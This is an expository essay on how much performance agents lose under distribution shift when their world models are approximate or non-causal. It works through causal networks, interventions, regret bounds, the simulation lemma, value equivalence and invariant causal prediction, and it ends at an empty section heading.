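# The regret of agents with approximate or non-causal world models under distribution shift

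## Causal models, distribution shifts and regret

A distribution shift occurs when the process that generates a system's data changes between training and use. For example, a diagnostic program may be used in a different hospital, or a robot may move to a floor with less grip. A system that has learned only which things tend to occur together can fail after such a shift. One proposal is that an agent (a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal) needs a causal model to perform well under distribution shift. A causal model describes what causes what, and can be used to compute the effect of an outside change. This proposal raises the questions of whether an agent that performs well under shift must have such a model, and how much performance an agent loses if its model is only approximately causal or not causal at all.

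Richens and Everitt (2024) answered the first question in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* by proving that, under certain conditions, an observer can recover an approximate causal model from the decisions of an agent that does well under enough shifts. The answer was not obvious beforehand. In slides for a talk on the paper, they list reasons to expect a yes (causal models help with generalisation and planning, and humans use them) and reasons to expect a no (causal models are hard to learn, they seem more powerful than necessary, and the best systems have no explicit ones). The last reason is a serious worry because deep learning can exploit many regularities that no causal diagram expresses, and some of them might be enough for good decisions.

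Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use "world model" for predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and more, and that one can even view a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, as implicitly containing a model. From here on, "world model" means a model that predicts the environment's next state from the current state and action. Such a model covers the effects of the agent's own actions, while a causal model also covers what happens when something else interferes with the environment.

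### Causal Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network has three parts: a set of variables, a graph of arrows between them with no loops, and a probability for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

$$P(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\prod_i P(V_i\mid \mathrm{Pa}_i)$$

Nothing here is causal yet. The network is causal if it also gives correct answers about interventions. Write do(X = x) for an outside change that fixes X at the value x. In a causal network, one gets the resulting probabilities by deleting the factor for X and leaving the rest alone:

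$$P(v\mid \mathrm{do}(x))=\prod_{i:\,V_i\neq X} P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

for every state v in which X equals x, and zero for every other state. The deletion makes sense because X's usual causes no longer determine it once somebody sets it by hand, while all the other mechanisms carry on as before.

Two variables are enough to show why the direction of an arrow matters. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) uses the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a region's stations divide up like this:

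| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 10% |
| Low | 20% | 40% |

In the table, 40% of stations are high, three quarters of the high ones are cold, and a third of the low ones are cold. A network with an arrow from altitude to temperature fits these figures exactly. So does a network with the arrow reversed, in which half the stations are cold, 60% of the cold ones are high, and 20% of the warm ones are high. No amount of data from this table could separate the two networks, but they make different predictions about heating every station, an intervention written do(temperature = warm). The network in which altitude causes temperature correctly predicts that 40% of the stations will still be high, since heating a station doesn't change its altitude. The reversed network predicts that only 20% will be high.

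Telling the two apart requires data from interventions or shifts, or extra assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, in addition to the joint distribution. To see how shifts can help, suppose a second region has the same physics but 80% of its stations are high. Three quarters of the high stations are still cold, but the share of cold stations that are high rises from 60% to 90%. Only the conditional probability that follows the causal arrow stays the same. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) build on this in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* with their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually alter only a few of the factors in the causal product. This is a claim about how the world tends to behave, and the definition of a causal network does not guarantee it.

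### Shifts as interventions

The same mathematics can describe a distribution shift. The slides by Richens and Everitt give the example of a medical assistant that learns from records of symptoms, treatments and actual diseases. In the records, people take painkillers when they feel ill. A new user always takes them, because a doctor has prescribed them for recurring headaches. In the diagram this is do(painkiller = yes), which cuts the link between feeling ill and taking painkillers but does not change how people fall ill.

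Fixing a variable at one value is a hard intervention. Local interventions are a wider class: they pass a variable's value through some function f without looking at any other variable. Hard interventions are the case where f is constant. Adding a fixed amount to every reading also counts, and so does swapping yes and no. The probability of each new value is the sum of the old probabilities of all the values that f maps to it:

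$$P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i;\sigma)=\sum_{v_i':\,f(v_i')=v_i}P(v_i'\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

where σ stands for the intervention. A local intervention need not cut a variable off from its causes. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, illustrate this with a coin toss that decides between a six-sided die (heads) and a twelve-sided one (tails). Add one to whatever comes up, turning a 12 into a 1. The chance of a 4 is now 1/12 after tails and 1/8 overall, so the result still depends on the coin.

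A single local intervention is deterministic, so it cannot produce every distribution. If a coin always lands heads, for example, no function of the outcome will make it land heads two thirds of the time. A mixed intervention achieves this by choosing at random between local interventions, applying do(coin = heads) with probability 2/3 and do(coin = tails) with probability 1/3. Adding random noise to a sensor is also a mixed intervention, made up of many small translations. Mixtures of hard interventions on all the variables at once can produce any joint distribution over those variables.

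A proof that agents must learn the causal graph can use local interventions and their mixtures as shifts, because these are compatible with every graph. It cannot allow every "soft" intervention. A soft intervention can give a variable new causes, for instance by making Y depend on X. If Y in fact causes X, the result is a loop, and the shift makes no sense. One would therefore have to know the graph before one could say which soft interventions are possible.

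Richens and Everitt name two kinds of shift that this framework leaves out, selection bias and changes in the set of variables. Selection bias occurs when the variables themselves affect which cases get into the data. Hospital records, for example, omit everybody who stayed at home. To represent this, the model needs an extra node for admission, and the data must be restricted to admitted cases. A mixed intervention could reproduce the resulting percentages, but it would misdescribe the mechanism behind them, which would matter at the next intervention. The set of variables changes when, for example, doctors begin to use a drug that did not exist during training. Richens and Everitt call a change in the agent's goal a task shift and keep it out of their main theorems.

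### Decision tasks and regret

We need an agent in the network to talk about performance. An influence diagram adds one by dividing the variables into chance nodes (the environment), a decision node (what the agent chooses) and a utility node (how well things turn out). Arrows into the decision node show what the agent can observe. Influence diagrams are older than this literature, and their arrows need not be causal. *Agent Incentives* (2021) assumes they are, so it uses the name causal influence diagram. The agent's policy π specifies the probabilities for the decision node, which the diagram leaves open.

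Regret, written δ, is the expected utility that the agent loses compared with the best policy π* for the same environment:

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

Regret compares a policy's performance after a shift with that of the best policy for the same shifted environment, not with its own performance before the shift. In an example with invented figures, the medical assistant observes only whether a patient takes painkillers. Thirty per cent of patients have the disease. Of these, 80% take painkillers, compared with 10% of the other patients. A correct diagnosis is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0. The best policy is to diagnose the disease whenever the patient takes painkillers, which is right 87% of the time. If every patient is then prescribed painkillers and takes them, this policy diagnoses the disease in everybody and is right 30% of the time. The best policy in the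 new environment is to diagnose it in nobody, which is right 70% of the time, so the old policy's regret is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The drop from 0.87 to 0.70 does not count towards regret, because taking painkillers no longer gives any information about the disease and no policy could have avoided the loss.

An agent that has the correct causal model and knows that a prescription explains the painkillers would delete the factor for painkillers, calculate that the probability of disease is still 30%, and have no regret.

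That example assumes that the agent is told about the shift. Richens and Everitt build this assumption into their definitions. Their agent takes a description of the shift as input and returns a policy, and it satisfies a regret bound if its regret is at most δ for every shift in a stated set. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same setup and calls an agent "robustly capable" only if its policy is optimal under every shift. Other work drops the assumption that the agent knows what has changed. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), which covers sequential decisions under partial observation, the planner maintains a joint probability distribution over the state of the environment and the shift that may have occurred.

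Diagnosis is an unmediated task because the decision does not affect the environment variables that determine utility. Naming a disease does not change who has it. In the diagram, no variable is both downstream of the decision and upstream of the utility. Ceriscioli and Mohan give a simple example of a mediated task, in which an agent controls a garden sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, and the utility rewards wet grass but penalises using the sprinkler. The task is mediated because the decision affects whether the grass is wet, which affects the utility. Most control problems are also mediated, and the theorems of Richens and Everitt do not cover mediated tasks.

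### Ways a model can be wrong

A causal model can have the right graph and slightly wrong numbers. The usual measure of this model error is the largest gap, ε, between a probability in the model and the true one:

$$|P'(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)|\le\epsilon$$

for every variable and every setting of its parents. If the assistant's model puts the disease at 35% of patients when the truth is 30%, ε is 0.05, and after the shift the assistant still makes the best decision.

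The model's graph can also be missing a weak link. Suppose the month slightly affects how fast grass dries, but the sprinkler agent's model has no arrow from month to wet grass. The model then uses one average probability where the true probability varies slightly with the month, and its error is at most the size of that variation. In practice this is another small error in the probabilities, so a model with either defect still counts as an approximate causal model.

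Getting an arrow backwards is much worse. The reversed weather-station network reproduces every percentage in the table, but its prediction for the effect of heating the stations is off by 20 percentage points. A model built purely on correlation fails in the same way. Schölkopf and colleagues cite the finding that the number of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe. A model built on that correlation may predict more births from more storks, although there is no direct causal link between them. The errors of these two non-causal models do not show up in a test on data from the training conditions, and collecting more of that data does not reduce them. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a statistical model's predictions can be arbitrarily inaccurate under intervention.

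A safe model need not predict from causes only. A model that does so is a causal predictor, whose inputs are the direct causes of its target, and it represents much less of the environment than a causal model does. A causal predictor of disease would have to ignore symptoms, since symptoms are effects. A causal model includes the arrow from disease to symptoms, so an agent can use it to infer an infection from a fever, and can also work out when an intervention, such as a drug that suppresses fever, has made that inference unreliable.

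### What it means to have a model

Whether an agent "has" a causal model depends on what counts as evidence. The clearest case is when engineers build an agent with an explicit, separate module that predicts what each action would lead to, which the agent uses to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) contrasts these model-based agents with model-free ones, which learn to act without such a module, though growing evidence suggests that they still learn implicit models.

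Researchers can look for an implicit model inside a trained network. Richens and Everitt discuss the example of a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activity encoded the state of the board. When the researchers altered that encoding directly, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation, but it comes from only one network and one fairly simple game.

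In the weakest sense, an agent has a causal model if its policy carries the same information as one. Richens and Everitt describe a low-regret agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that an observer who knows the policy for every shift can work out the information in the model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use "contain" similarly for models that predict the next state, to mean that the policy encodes all the information required to simulate the environment. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, calls the term "world model" misleading here because it suggests that part of the agent does the modelling, whereas the theorem concerns only behaviour. The post compares the result to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in decision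 theory, which shows that a utility function can be reconstructed from the choices of anyone who obeys certain axioms, whether or not they represent such a function internally. The objection to the term seems right, since a giant lookup table listing the correct policy for every possible shift would have a causal model in the informational sense without representing one internally.

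## How errors in a causal model turn into lost performance

An error in an agent's causal model lowers performance only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose an agent estimates the value of each available action to within η and takes the action with the highest estimate. At worst, the estimate for the chosen action is η too high and the estimate for the best action is η too low, so regret is at most 2η. If the best action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than 2η, the agent still chooses it, and regret is zero.

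Both cases can arise for the medical assistant once every patient takes painkillers. If 30% of patients are ill and the model estimates 35%, its value for each diagnosis is off by 0.05, which is too little to close the gap of 0.40 between them. But a shift can increase regret without increasing the model's errors. If 46% of patients are ill and the model estimates 51%, η is still 0.05, but the assistant diagnoses the disease in everybody and is right 46% of the time instead of 54%, a regret of 0.08.

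### From wrong probabilities to wrong values

Richens and Everitt's Theorem 3 relates errors in a causal model's probabilities to regret. It is the converse of their result that an observer can recover a causal model from a low-regret agent. An agent that has the exact causal model, including all common causes, can work out an optimal policy for every soft intervention that creates no loop. If the model's probabilities are each only within a small ε of the truth, the agent can find policies whose regret grows linearly in ε.

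Richens and Everitt write each probability in the model as the true one plus an error of at most ε. They multiply these together to get the probability of a complete state of affairs, then divide by the probability of what the agent has observed, because the agent bases its decision on that observation. After they drop all terms in ε² and higher, the regret is at most ε·g(θ), where θ stands for the true probabilities in the environment. They never bound g, so the theorem shows that the bound is linear in ε but not how steep it is. g can be large if the product contains many probabilities or if the probability in the denominator is small.

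A simpler argument gives an explicit constant for the first of these. Call each variable's conditional probability given its parents a mechanism, and measure the error in a mechanism by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. (For a yes/no variable this is just the gap in the probability of "yes". For a variable with k values, gaps of ε in the individual probabilities can add up to a total variation of kε/2.) Start with the true environment and replace its N mechanisms with the model's versions one at a time. Each replacement moves the joint distribution by at most ε, so all of them together move it by at most Nε. If utility lies between 0 and 1, the expected utility of any policy then changes by at most Nε. Treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision with η = Nε gives

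$$\delta\le 2N\epsilon$$

With ten mechanisms and ε = 0.01, regret is at most 0.2. With fifty mechanisms and the same ε, the bound is 1, which is the largest possible regret, so it is no longer informative. N counts only mechanisms that affect the utility or the agent's observations, so irrelevant detail in the environment does not loosen the bound.

The same bound holds after any local intervention, so one limit on an approximate causal model's errors covers a whole family of shifts. Fixing a variable deletes its mechanism from the product, along with any error in that mechanism. Other local interventions relabel or merge a variable's values, which cannot increase total variation, and a mixture of interventions only averages the errors. The argument does not work for the reversed weather-station network because its factors, although they fit the training data perfectly, are not the mechanisms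 that an intervention removes or leaves alone.

The small denominator in g is a problem when regret is counted separately for each observation. Suppose that 0.1% of patients have a rare disease but the model's estimate is 1.1%, an error of 0.01. All the ill patients have a rash, as do 1% of the healthy ones, and the model has both of these figures right. A patient with a rash has a 9% chance of being ill, but the model puts it at 53%. The assistant therefore diagnoses the disease in everybody with a rash, and its regret among those patients is about 0.82. Only 1.1% of patients have a rash, so regret averaged over all patients is about 0.009, which is within the limit of 0.02 for one faulty mechanism. The guarantee on average regret holds even though regret is high for patients with a rash. To guarantee low regret at each observation, ε has to be small compared with the probability of that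 observation, not just compared with 1.

### Errors that add up over time

Most agents make many decisions in a row, which is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state whose probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1−γ). Here ε is the total-variation error in the model's next-state distribution, at the state and action where that error is largest. If the state consists of several variables, each with its own mechanism, their errors add up within a step as above.

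Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the basic result, the simulation lemma, in 2002 while studying how an agent should explore. Let Δ be the largest error in the model's estimate of a policy's return, and assume that the agent knows the rewards. At each step the model puts at most ε of its probability on the wrong next states. The values of two states differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so this mistake costs at most γε/(1−γ). The estimates of the next states' values may themselves be off by Δ, which adds γΔ. Putting the two together gives Δ ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γΔ, and therefore

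$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

An agent that plans with the model compares estimates that can be off in opposite directions, as with a single decision. Its regret is therefore at most twice the error bound for one estimate, or 2γε/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the regret bound is 1.8, and the maximum return is 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 198, which is vacuous because the maximum return is only 100. The bound can exceed the maximum return because the proof adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1.

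Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, fix this by tracking how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1−ε of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1−ε)^t is left. With known rewards, the error in a policy's return is then at most

$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

In effect, model error makes the future count for less by lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−ε). The regret bound is again twice Δ. For ε = 0.01:

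| Discount γ | Maximum return | Regret bound from the simulation lemma | Regret bound from Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 99.5 |

The last entry is now possible, but it guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr prove that their limit on Δ is exact by constructing a case that reaches it. In the true environment, a rewarding state lasts forever, while the model predicts a probability ε per step of moving to a worthless state. The model badly underestimates the return, but regret is zero because the example offers no choice of actions. The example therefore shows that the limit on prediction error is tight, but not that a planner can lose twice that amount.

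They also treat tasks that last a fixed number of steps, H, without discounting. The older limit on prediction error is εH(H−1)/2, which grows with the square of the task's length. For ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the old limit is 49.5 out of a possible 100, and the new one is 36.6. At 1,000 steps, the old limit is 4,995, which exceeds the maximum possible error of 1,000, and the new one is about 900.

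Part of this growth comes from collecting a reward at every step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyses an agent that simulates each candidate action for H steps and scores only the final state, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated distribution drifts from the true one by at most Hε in total variation (and never by more than 1), so the value error is at most Hε plus any error in the scoring. This bound grows linearly with H because the drift affects only one reward. If the scoring is perfect, 20 steps with ε = 0.01 give a value error of at most 0.2 and a regret of at most 0.4.

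Total variation is a crude measure for a robot's position, since a prediction that misses by a millimetre counts as completely wrong. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures error as a distance instead, for environments without randomness. The result needs limits on how far a small difference can stretch: L_f for one step of the environment, L_π for the policy's choice of action and L_r for the reward. Write K for 1 + L_π, which counts a difference in state together with the difference in action that it leads to. If the model's predicted state is never off by more than ε_dyn in one step, and the rewards are known, the error in return is at most

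$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{K L_r}{1-\gamma K L_f}\cdot\epsilon_{dyn}$$

provided that γKL_f is below 1. Take γ = 0.9 and L_f = L_r = 1. For a policy that ignores the state (L_π = 0), the factor in front of ε_dyn is 90. For one that reacts slightly to the state (L_π = 0.1), it is 990. At γ = 0.95 the second policy breaks the condition and there is no guarantee at all. A policy that responds to the state can steer the true and simulated trajectories apart once they differ, although in practice feedback often does the opposite and corrects errors. The formula gives no credit for that.

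### Accurate on average, or accurate everywhere

All the limits so far use the error at the worst state, or the worst setting of a variable's parents. Training provides something weaker, a low average error over the states in the training data. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of the simulation lemma that needs only an average, but the average is over the states and actions that the evaluated policy encounters in the real environment:

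$$\Delta\le\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big\|\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

Here V_max is the largest possible return, d^π is the distribution of states and actions under the policy π, and the norm is twice the total variation. Jiang describes this error as growing linearly with the horizon, while *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the growth in the simulation lemma as quadratic. These are compatible because V_max itself contains a factor of 1/(1−γ), which Jiang counts separately.

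Low training error carries over to this average only if the training data cover what the policy will encounter. If no state-action pair is more than C times as common under the policy as in the data, the average error under the policy is at most C times the training error. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1% of a robot's training steps were on wet floors, where its model's error is 0.5, and that the error elsewhere is 0.001. The average training error is about 0.006. In a building where 60% of the steps are on wet floors, C is 60 and the average error is about 0.3, although neither the model nor the physics of wet floors has changed. If the training data contained no wet floors, C would be infinite, and we could not use the training error to predict how the robot would perform there.

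Even when the environment does not shift, a new policy can lead the agent to states the training data did not cover, where the model may be wrong. The survey's second version of the simulation lemma has one term for the model's error on the training data and another for the difference between the evaluated policy and the one that collected the data. Planning is risky because it searches for policies with high estimated returns, and some estimates are high only because the model is wrong about states the data did not cover.

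Jiang points to another gap between theory and practice. Many deep-learning systems predict a single next image and train on the squared distance between its pixels and the real ones, but a small loss of this kind does not imply a small error in total variation. He cites 2017 work by Talvitie in which learned models produced images that the real system could never generate, after which errors often built up badly. Jiang therefore suspects that errors compound in learned models less because of the number of steps than because the one-step error was never small in total variation, as the theory requires.

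A causal model can narrow the gap between average and worst-case error because its parts are reusable. An environment with 20 yes/no variables has over a million joint states, and no realistic dataset covers them all. If each variable has two parents, the causal model has only 80 conditional probabilities, four per variable, and the data need to cover each variable's four parent settings often enough. A shift that produces a new combination of values may still involve only familiar settings of each variable's parents. This advantage depends on having the right graph, and it disappears if the shift makes some parent setting common that was missing from the data.

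### Errors that cost nothing until something changes

The bounds treat every error in the next state as harmful, but many are harmless. Suppose two doors lead to two equally good rooms and an agent's model has the doors swapped. Its error in total variation is 1, the largest possible, and its regret is zero. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise. A planner uses a model to perform updates of the form

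$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

where v assigns a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies π and value functions v, if they produce the same updates for all of them. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will behave identically with either model.

If the reward in one of the rooms disappears, the agent with the swapped doors walks into the empty room, and an error that used to be harmless now loses it the whole difference in reward between the rooms. Grimm and colleagues would say that the new task has added a value function on which the two models disagree. They prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only the true model is left. For a world with 10 states and 4 actions, their formula gives at most 200 dimensions of freedom in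 the transition probabilities if the model has to be right about all four actions and five independent value functions, and none if it has to be right about ten. A change in the environment's dynamics, by contrast, alters the true transition probabilities, so even a model that was right for every value function needs updating, and the agent has to know which part to update.

Value equivalence is attractive when an agent lacks the capacity to model everything accurately. Grimm and colleagues show that standard training, which fits the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They collected data with a random policy, restricted the models' capacity, and tested the resulting policies in the same environments. On two small tasks, a grid of four rooms and a ball-catching game, models trained for value equivalence beat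 the standard ones at every capacity shown, with the largest margins at the lowest capacities. They also did well on a pole-balancing task. None of these tests changed the task or the dynamics after training, so they measure the benefit of ignoring irrelevant detail but not the harm if that detail later becomes relevant.

MuZero, DeepMind's system for board games and Atari games, plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and its own choices of action. The model is not trained to predict the next image. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects MuZero's training loss to a version of the value equivalence principle that requires a model to give the right long-run value for each policy in a set. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on a pole-balancing task, 30 on a lunar-landing task and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared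 the returns their models predicted with the real ones. The models were less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that collected the data, which limited how much planning could improve the agent's existing policy. MuZero's search reduces the effect of these errors by favouring actions that its learned policy already rates highly, for which the model is more accurate. Changing the policy was enough to expose the errors, even though the environments were deterministic and did not change.

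In random environments, this way of training can give a wrong model a lower loss than the true one. Jiang gives an example in which the first move leads to state A or state C with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right does the reverse. A false model replaces both states with a single state that gives a reward of 1/2 whatever the agent does. When the loss compares a sampled reward prediction with the actual reward, the false model has an average loss of 1/4 and the true model 1/2. The best policy, which goes left in A and right in C, gets a reward of 1 in reality but only 1/2 under the false model, so an agent planning with that model would have no reason to check which state it is in.

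### When the agent has to infer the shift

Theorem 3 and the bound of 2Nε assume that somebody tells the agent what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* removes that assumption for sequential tasks. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state and keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state. The causal version splits the transition into separate mechanisms and extends the belief to pairs of a state s and a shift σ. After taking action a and observing o′, the agent updates it by

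$$b'(s',\sigma)\propto O(s',o')\sum_s b(s,\sigma)\,P(s'\mid s,a;\sigma)$$

where O is 1 if the observation fits the new state and 0 otherwise. A delivery rover moved to a colder city, for instance, could weigh up whether its wheels are slipping or its camera is failing, since the two changes would lead to different observations.

For a fixed number of steps, the best achievable return in an ordinary POMDP is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief, and standard planning algorithms rely on this. This property can fail under general uncertainty about the dynamics. In their main theorem, Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that it still holds when the uncertainty is over a given set of interventions in a known causal model. The same kinds of algorithm therefore still apply, although the belief has to cover every combination of state and shift, and there may be very many of these.

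An agent can't always tell from its observations how a shift changed the environment. In one of their examples, a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time. Something may have turned half of the tails into heads, or it may have turned all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both explanations fit the fair coin, but for a coin that originally landed heads 80% of the time, the first predicts 90% heads and the second 60%. So an agent can predict perfectly in its present environment and still be unsure what the same shift would do in another.

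The paper contains no experiments and no regret bound, but the medical assistant example illustrates how much performance an agent can lose while inferring whether its environment has changed. Suppose the assistant has the correct causal model and thinks it equally likely that nothing has changed or that every patient now has a prescription for painkillers. In fact nothing has changed. If the first patient takes painkillers, the assistant puts the chance of disease at 41% and diagnoses no disease, whereas the best policy would diagnose it. Once the assistant sees a patient who does not take painkillers, it rules out the universal prescription and makes the best decision every time from then on. Its expected total loss is about a quarter of a correct diagnosis, however many patients follow.

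The assistant does much worse if neither of its two hypotheses describes the real shift. Suppose doctors have prescribed painkillers to a random half of the patients. The first patient without painkillers again rules out the hypothesis that every patient was prescribed them, so the assistant concludes that nothing has changed and goes back to its old policy. That policy is now right 58.5% of the time, while diagnosing nobody would be right 70% of the time. The assistant loses 0.115 per patient for as long as it considers only those two hypotheses, even though every mechanism in its original causal model was correct.

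## What a non-causal model costs, and when it is the better choice

After a shift, a predictor that has learned only correlations can do much worse than an approximate causal model. It can also lose nothing, and it sometimes beats a predictor that uses only causes. The outcome depends on which part of the environment changes, how much it changes, and whether the agent knows about the change. An example with three variables can be worked out exactly.

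### A cause, a target and an effect

Let X be a standard normal random variable. Y equals X plus noise, and Z equals Y plus more noise, where both noises are independent and standard normal. X could be a patient's exposure to an infection, Y the severity of the disease, and Z a blood test. The agent predicts Y from X and Z, and its loss is the squared error. After training, the laboratory buys a new machine that adds a constant k to every value of Z. This is the local intervention do(Z = Z + k).

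On the training data, the best prediction is the average (X + Z)/2. X misses Y by one noise term and Z misses it by the other, so averaging them gives an expected squared error of 0.5. With the new machine, the prediction is also off by k/2, and the error becomes

$$0.5+\frac{k^2}{4}$$

The causal predictor ignores the blood test and predicts X. Its error is 1 for every k, so the two predictors have equal error when k² = 2, or k ≈ 1.41.

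An agent that has the full causal model and knows k does better than either the regression or the causal predictor. It subtracts k from Z and averages the result with X, which keeps its error at 0.5. No policy can do better, so if utility is minus the squared error, the regression's regret is k²/4 and the causal predictor's is always 0.5. If the agent's estimate of k is off by m, its error is 0.5 + m²/4, which is still below the causal predictor's as long as m is less than 1.41.

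Knowing k does not help an agent whose model has its causal arrows reversed. A network that runs from Z to Y to X fits the training data as well as the true one. Nothing causes Z in the reversed network, which implies that adding k to Z leaves the relation between Y and the inputs X and Z unchanged. An agent with this model therefore still predicts (X + Z)/2 after hearing about the new machine. It expects an error of 0.5 but gets 0.5 + k²/4.

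Now suppose the agent doesn't know k but knows that its size is at most κ. It can put a weight w on Z and the rest, 1 − w, on X. Its error is then

$$(1-w)^2+w^2+w^2k^2$$

where the terms come from the noise in Y, the noise in Z and the shift. The worst case is a shift of size κ. The weight that minimises the worst-case error is w = 1/(2 + κ²), which gives an error of at most

$$1-\frac{1}{2+\kappa^2}$$

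For κ² = 2, the agent should put a quarter of the weight on Z, and its error is at most 0.75. The table compares this compromise with the other predictors.

| Shift k | Regression, (X + Z)/2 | Causal predictor, X | Compromise, ¾X + ¼Z | Causal model, k known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 1.19 | 0.50 |
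| 10 | 25.50 | 1 | 6.88 | 0.50 |

The causal predictor is the safest choice if the shift is unknown and could be any size. A compromise is better if the shift is unknown but limited, and a causal model combined with knowledge of the shift beats both. The compromise in the table still beats the causal predictor beyond the limit it was built for, up to a k of about 2.45.

Knowing about a shift helps less when the shift is random. If the new machine adds fresh noise with variance τ² to each test instead of a constant, an agent that knows this still cannot subtract the noise. Its best option is to give Z a weight of 1/(2 + τ²), for an error of 1 − 1/(2 + τ²). With τ² = 2, the error is 0.75, the same as the worst case for the uninformed compromise.

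### Causal predictors in the worst case

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a general version of the causal predictor's guarantee. They call a set of input variables invariant if the target's distribution given those variables is the same in every task. Their Theorem 1 shows that the predictor that uses only the invariant set has the smallest worst-case error over all test distributions that preserve this conditional distribution, however the other variables change.

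The blood test shows why, because one distribution in the class is a broken machine that reports pure noise. Z then contains no information about Y, so every predictor has an error of at least 1 on that distribution. The causal predictor has an error of exactly 1 on every distribution in the class, so no predictor has a lower worst-case error. This proof depends on including the broken machine, and an agent that can rule out such extreme changes has no reason to prepare for them.

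A target's direct causes form an invariant set as long as the shift does not act on the target itself and no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes. Other sets may be invariant too. If the machine never changes, X and Z together are invariant and predict better than X alone. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore test which sets of predictors look invariant across the training tasks and, among those, keep the one with the lowest validation error, even if it contains effects. They contrast this with invariant causal prediction, a method for finding causes that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016, which keeps only the variables that appear in every invariant set. When all the training tasks are identical, every set is invariant, so that method keeps no variables and is useless for prediction.

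Neither method can show from training data that a set will stay invariant in the test task. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong, untestable assumption, and they doubt that anyone can prove anything useful about unseen tasks without a similar one.

Using everything stable can also make a predictor worse. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) constructs a case with three yes/no variables. The target affects a variable whose mechanism may change, and both of these affect a third variable whose mechanism is stable. A predictor that uses the stable mechanism, and treats the changeable variable as if somebody had set it by hand, can have a larger error than one that always predicts the target's average. This is because the shift can alter which cases end up with which value of the changeable variable, which changes the predictor's relation to the target even though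 the mechanism it uses is stable.

Worst-case results don't show how the predictors compare on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study tasks in which Z equals gY plus noise, with g drawn at random for each task. If g averages zero, a regression that pools a few training tasks has an average error on new tasks at least as large as the causal predictor's. But an average of zero would be unusual for a blood test, because it means a high result is as likely to go with mild disease as with severe disease. If g has some other average, the causal predictor is guaranteed to have the lower average error only when g varies enough between tasks.

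With very many training tasks, the pooled regression would learn how reliable Z is on average, and no other linear predictor could have a lower average error on new tasks drawn in the same way. The causal predictor would keep its worst-case guarantee but lose its advantage on average.

### Preparing for shifts of limited size

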